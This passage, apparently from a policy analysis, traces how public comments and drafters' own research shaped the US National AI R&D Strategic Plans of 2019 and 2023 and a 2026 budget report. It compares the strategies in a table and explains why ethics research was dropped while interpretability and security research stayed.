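Some requests got a mixed answer. GCRI wanted Indigenous peoples to have a voice in AI ethics, and the Council mentioned Indigenous groups in its chapter on standards. GCRI also wanted to include rivals such as China in international forums "where appropriate". The Council told agencies to weigh the benefits and risks of talking to adversaries, but elsewhere it wanted to work with allies to keep advanced AI away from adversaries.

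None of the three additions appears among the metrics the government planned to use to judge its progress. The Computing Community Consortium (2022), a body that promotes computing research, had relayed the government's call for "goals, priorities, and metrics". The metrics in the finished plan include total spending on AI research, the number of scholarships, and the number of people using NAIRR, the shared computing resource. An agency could do well on all of these without funding any projects on ethics, sustainability or certification.

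### Why a match doesn't prove influence

Suppose officials in 2022 had discarded every letter unread. If 60 letters each made seven requests, and officials already planned to include a third of those 420 requests, 140 would appear to have succeeded. A typical commenter would find two or three of their requests in the new plan and might well take credit for them.

Officials had other reasons to make the changes GCRI wanted. Between the two updates, Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, which required the plan to cover environmental and ethical issues. That alone could explain the heading on sustainable AI. The administration that wrote the 2023 plan also cared about equity, which could explain the reference to Indigenous groups.

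Commenters and officials also read the same research. GCRI cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper that the Council had already cited in 2019. Commenters also take wording from the plan. GCRI's letter quotes the government's sentence about value alignment, so if that sentence had appeared again in 2023, it would not have been evidence of GCRI's influence.

Some of the most important additions can't have come from the comments. The Council discussed GPT-4 in the 2023 plan, but OpenAI released it a year after comments closed. The same could happen on a larger scale with the next plan, because its commenters wrote in May 2025 about models that companies have since replaced several times.

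Unusual details are better evidence that a comment influenced the plan than shared themes are. The mention of LEED is a fairly good example, although GCRI's researchers had also published a paper on AI certification in 2021, and an official could have read that instead of the letter.

The best match is CSET's 2022 letter, in which CSET advised judging AI for vehicle maintenance by repair times. The Council made the same point with the same example in 2023. It also advised testers to look at performance under different conditions and restrict a system to the conditions where it works well, which follows naturally from CSET's warning about averages.

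CSET had less success with its larger request, for caution about funding "general-purpose" and "human-like" AI. The 2019 plan had a heading for each. In 2023 the Council dropped the heading on human-like AI but still described general-purpose AI as a goal.

### Credit where officials gave it

In one case the government said outright that comments had changed the plan. Many people who answered the 2018 request wanted federal researchers to work more closely with companies, and the Council wrote that it added Strategy 8, on partnerships, "as a result".

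The comments presumably helped, but officials were already moving toward working more with industry. The White House had held a summit with industry in May 2018, and in February 2019 the president ordered agencies to work with the private sector on AI.

The 2019 plan also cites a comment in a footnote, a letter from Yolanda Gil of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the United States. The Council used it to support the claims that recent advances had taken decades of research and that understanding human intelligence would need large investments in shared resources.

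Gil had other ways to reach officials. She helped lead a 20-year roadmap for AI research organised by the Computing Community Consortium, which the National Science Foundation funds. The Council also cited the roadmap. The consortium also sent its own comment (Wright, 2019, *White House Releases National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*). An official on the drafting team could have come across the same ideas in a letter, at a workshop and in a published report.

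The people who draft the plan have the most direct way to get their ideas into it. In its 2023 ethics chapter, the Council argued that making AI understandable would require research on communication, because people overestimate how well they understand each other. The endnote cites a 2020 article by A. Mannes, and the drafting team included Aaron Mannes of the Department of Homeland Security.

Michael Littman, another drafter, had moved to the National Science Foundation from Brown University. Before that, he chaired the panel that wrote a 2021 report on the future of AI, which the Council also cited. The government wants people who know the research, so this is not improper, but it helps explain why an outsider with an equally good article needs more luck to be cited.

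### Nine strategies become six focus areas

The 2023 plan has no successor, so the closest thing to a new list of priorities is in the yearly budget report that NITRD's office prepares. In the May 2026 report, the Council described six focus areas for federal AI research. They follow the order of the 2023 strategies closely enough that comparing the two lists shows what officials removed.

| 2023 strategy | 2026 focus area | Main change |
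|---|---|---|
| 1. Fundamental and responsible research | Next-generation AI research | "Responsible" is gone |
| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Human-AI collaboration to raise productivity | Free speech and military uses are more prominent |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | None | The strategy has disappeared |
| 4. Safety and security | Security and resilience | Long-term risks are gone; control of AI systems is explicit |
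| 5. Datasets and test environments | Datasets, testbeds and training resources | Open-weight models are included |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Standards, benchmarks and evaluation | Wide adoption is now an aim |
| 7. Workforce | None under AI | Covered in a separate education category |
| 8 and 9. Partnerships and international collaboration | Partnerships for American competitiveness | Two strategies have become one |

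Officials clearly worked from the 2023 text. In that version, the Council wanted investment to drive "responsible innovation that will serve the public good". The aim in the matching 2026 sentence is to "drive innovation and maintain U.S. dominance in AI". Officials made a smaller edit to a sentence about how computing research created new industries. In 2023 the credit went to universities "with federal funding", and in 2026 it goes to "research institutions", with no mention of who paid.

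Parts of the ethics strategy now appear elsewhere. The focus area on collaboration includes reducing AI's risks and helping American workers. Privacy is a separate topic under cybersecurity, with research on how to build protections into systems. The AI section does not cover fairness and bias, which appeared throughout the 2023 plan, or environmental sustainability.

Safety research did better, mainly under the name of security. The Council still wants work on "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", on resistance to attack and on ways to evaluate AI. In 2023 it discussed interpretability mostly as an ethical issue, a way for people to make sense of decisions that affect them, but now it groups interpretability with defences against hackers. Existential risk is missing, as is specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical target without doing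 the intended task.

The budget report's omission of ethics should be interpreted cautiously, because its AI section takes up less than two pages, while the 2023 plan had 38. An agency can also still fund a study of bias and report the money under AI. But the Council included data centre permits, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the omission.

### Why ethics went and interpretability stayed

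The change of president mostly explains this. The new administration ended grants on diversity and misinformation, and its officials removed related language from one document after another. But party alone doesn't explain it, because the first Trump administration kept the ethics strategy in 2019 and called for more research on the subject. Michael Kratsios signed that plan, and he chaired the Council when it published the 2026 report. The White House's view of the subject changed between the two Trump administrations.

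The public comments of 2025 probably had little effect on the 2026 budget request, which the president sent to Congress on 2 May 2025, three days after the call for comments on the R&D plan opened. The descriptions of the focus areas came a year later, so officials could have drawn on the comments when writing them. But the Council tied the descriptions to the Action Plan, and the phrase about interpretability, controllability and steerability had already appeared in the White House's research memo of September 2025.

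The influence of organised interests on the plan is harder to assess. The new emphasis on productivity and wide adoption fits the request by ITIF, a think tank, that federal research concentrate on "unlocking AI". But the administration wanted faster adoption before ITIF wrote, so this match, like GCRI's, may not show influence. No commenter in 2018 asked the government to remove any of the strategies, including the one on ethics. Kratsios worked for the AI company Scale between his two spells in government, though nothing in these documents shows that the job affected their content.

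The law has protected ethics research only weakly so far. The National AI Initiative Act still requires the plan to explain how agencies will support this research, but it doesn't require a separate strategy for it or a place for it among the focus areas of a budget report. The requirement will matter more when OSTP finally publishes a new plan, because officials will have to write something on the subject. A commenter could make that easier by submitting a short passage that meets the requirement and fits the administration's aims, such as one on whether medical AI works equally well for rural patients.

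### What gives a comment a chance

The evidence comes from a handful of documents, so it supports only modest advice. Comments seem to do best when officials already want to move in the same direction, as was the case with partnerships in 2019 and ethics training in 2023. This limits their influence, but they can still be useful. An official who has decided to write about certification still has to decide what to say, and using an example from a comment may be the quickest way to do that.

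Specific material therefore seems more likely to reach the plan than broad appeals. CSET's repair times and GCRI's LEED example are small, concrete and easy to reuse. It probably also helps to publish ideas where officials can cite them and to present them at workshops officials attend, as Gil and the consortium did.

Reframing a research topic can keep it on the agenda when governments change. Interpretability has been presented as a matter of trust, then ethics, then security, though the research itself has changed little. The drawback is that a topic that depends on one argument can lose its funding when officials lose interest in that argument. The White House dropped interpretability from its research memo two months after the Council had listed it as a priority. Some topics are also hard to reframe. Research on racial bias, for example, is hard to present as a security measure without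 leaving out most of the reasons for doing it.

The space a commenter gives to a request may also matter. GCRI wrote two paragraphs on training and a long one on certification, and both subjects became more prominent in the 2023 plan. GCRI gave the moral status of nonhumans half a sentence and did not suggest what an agency might fund.
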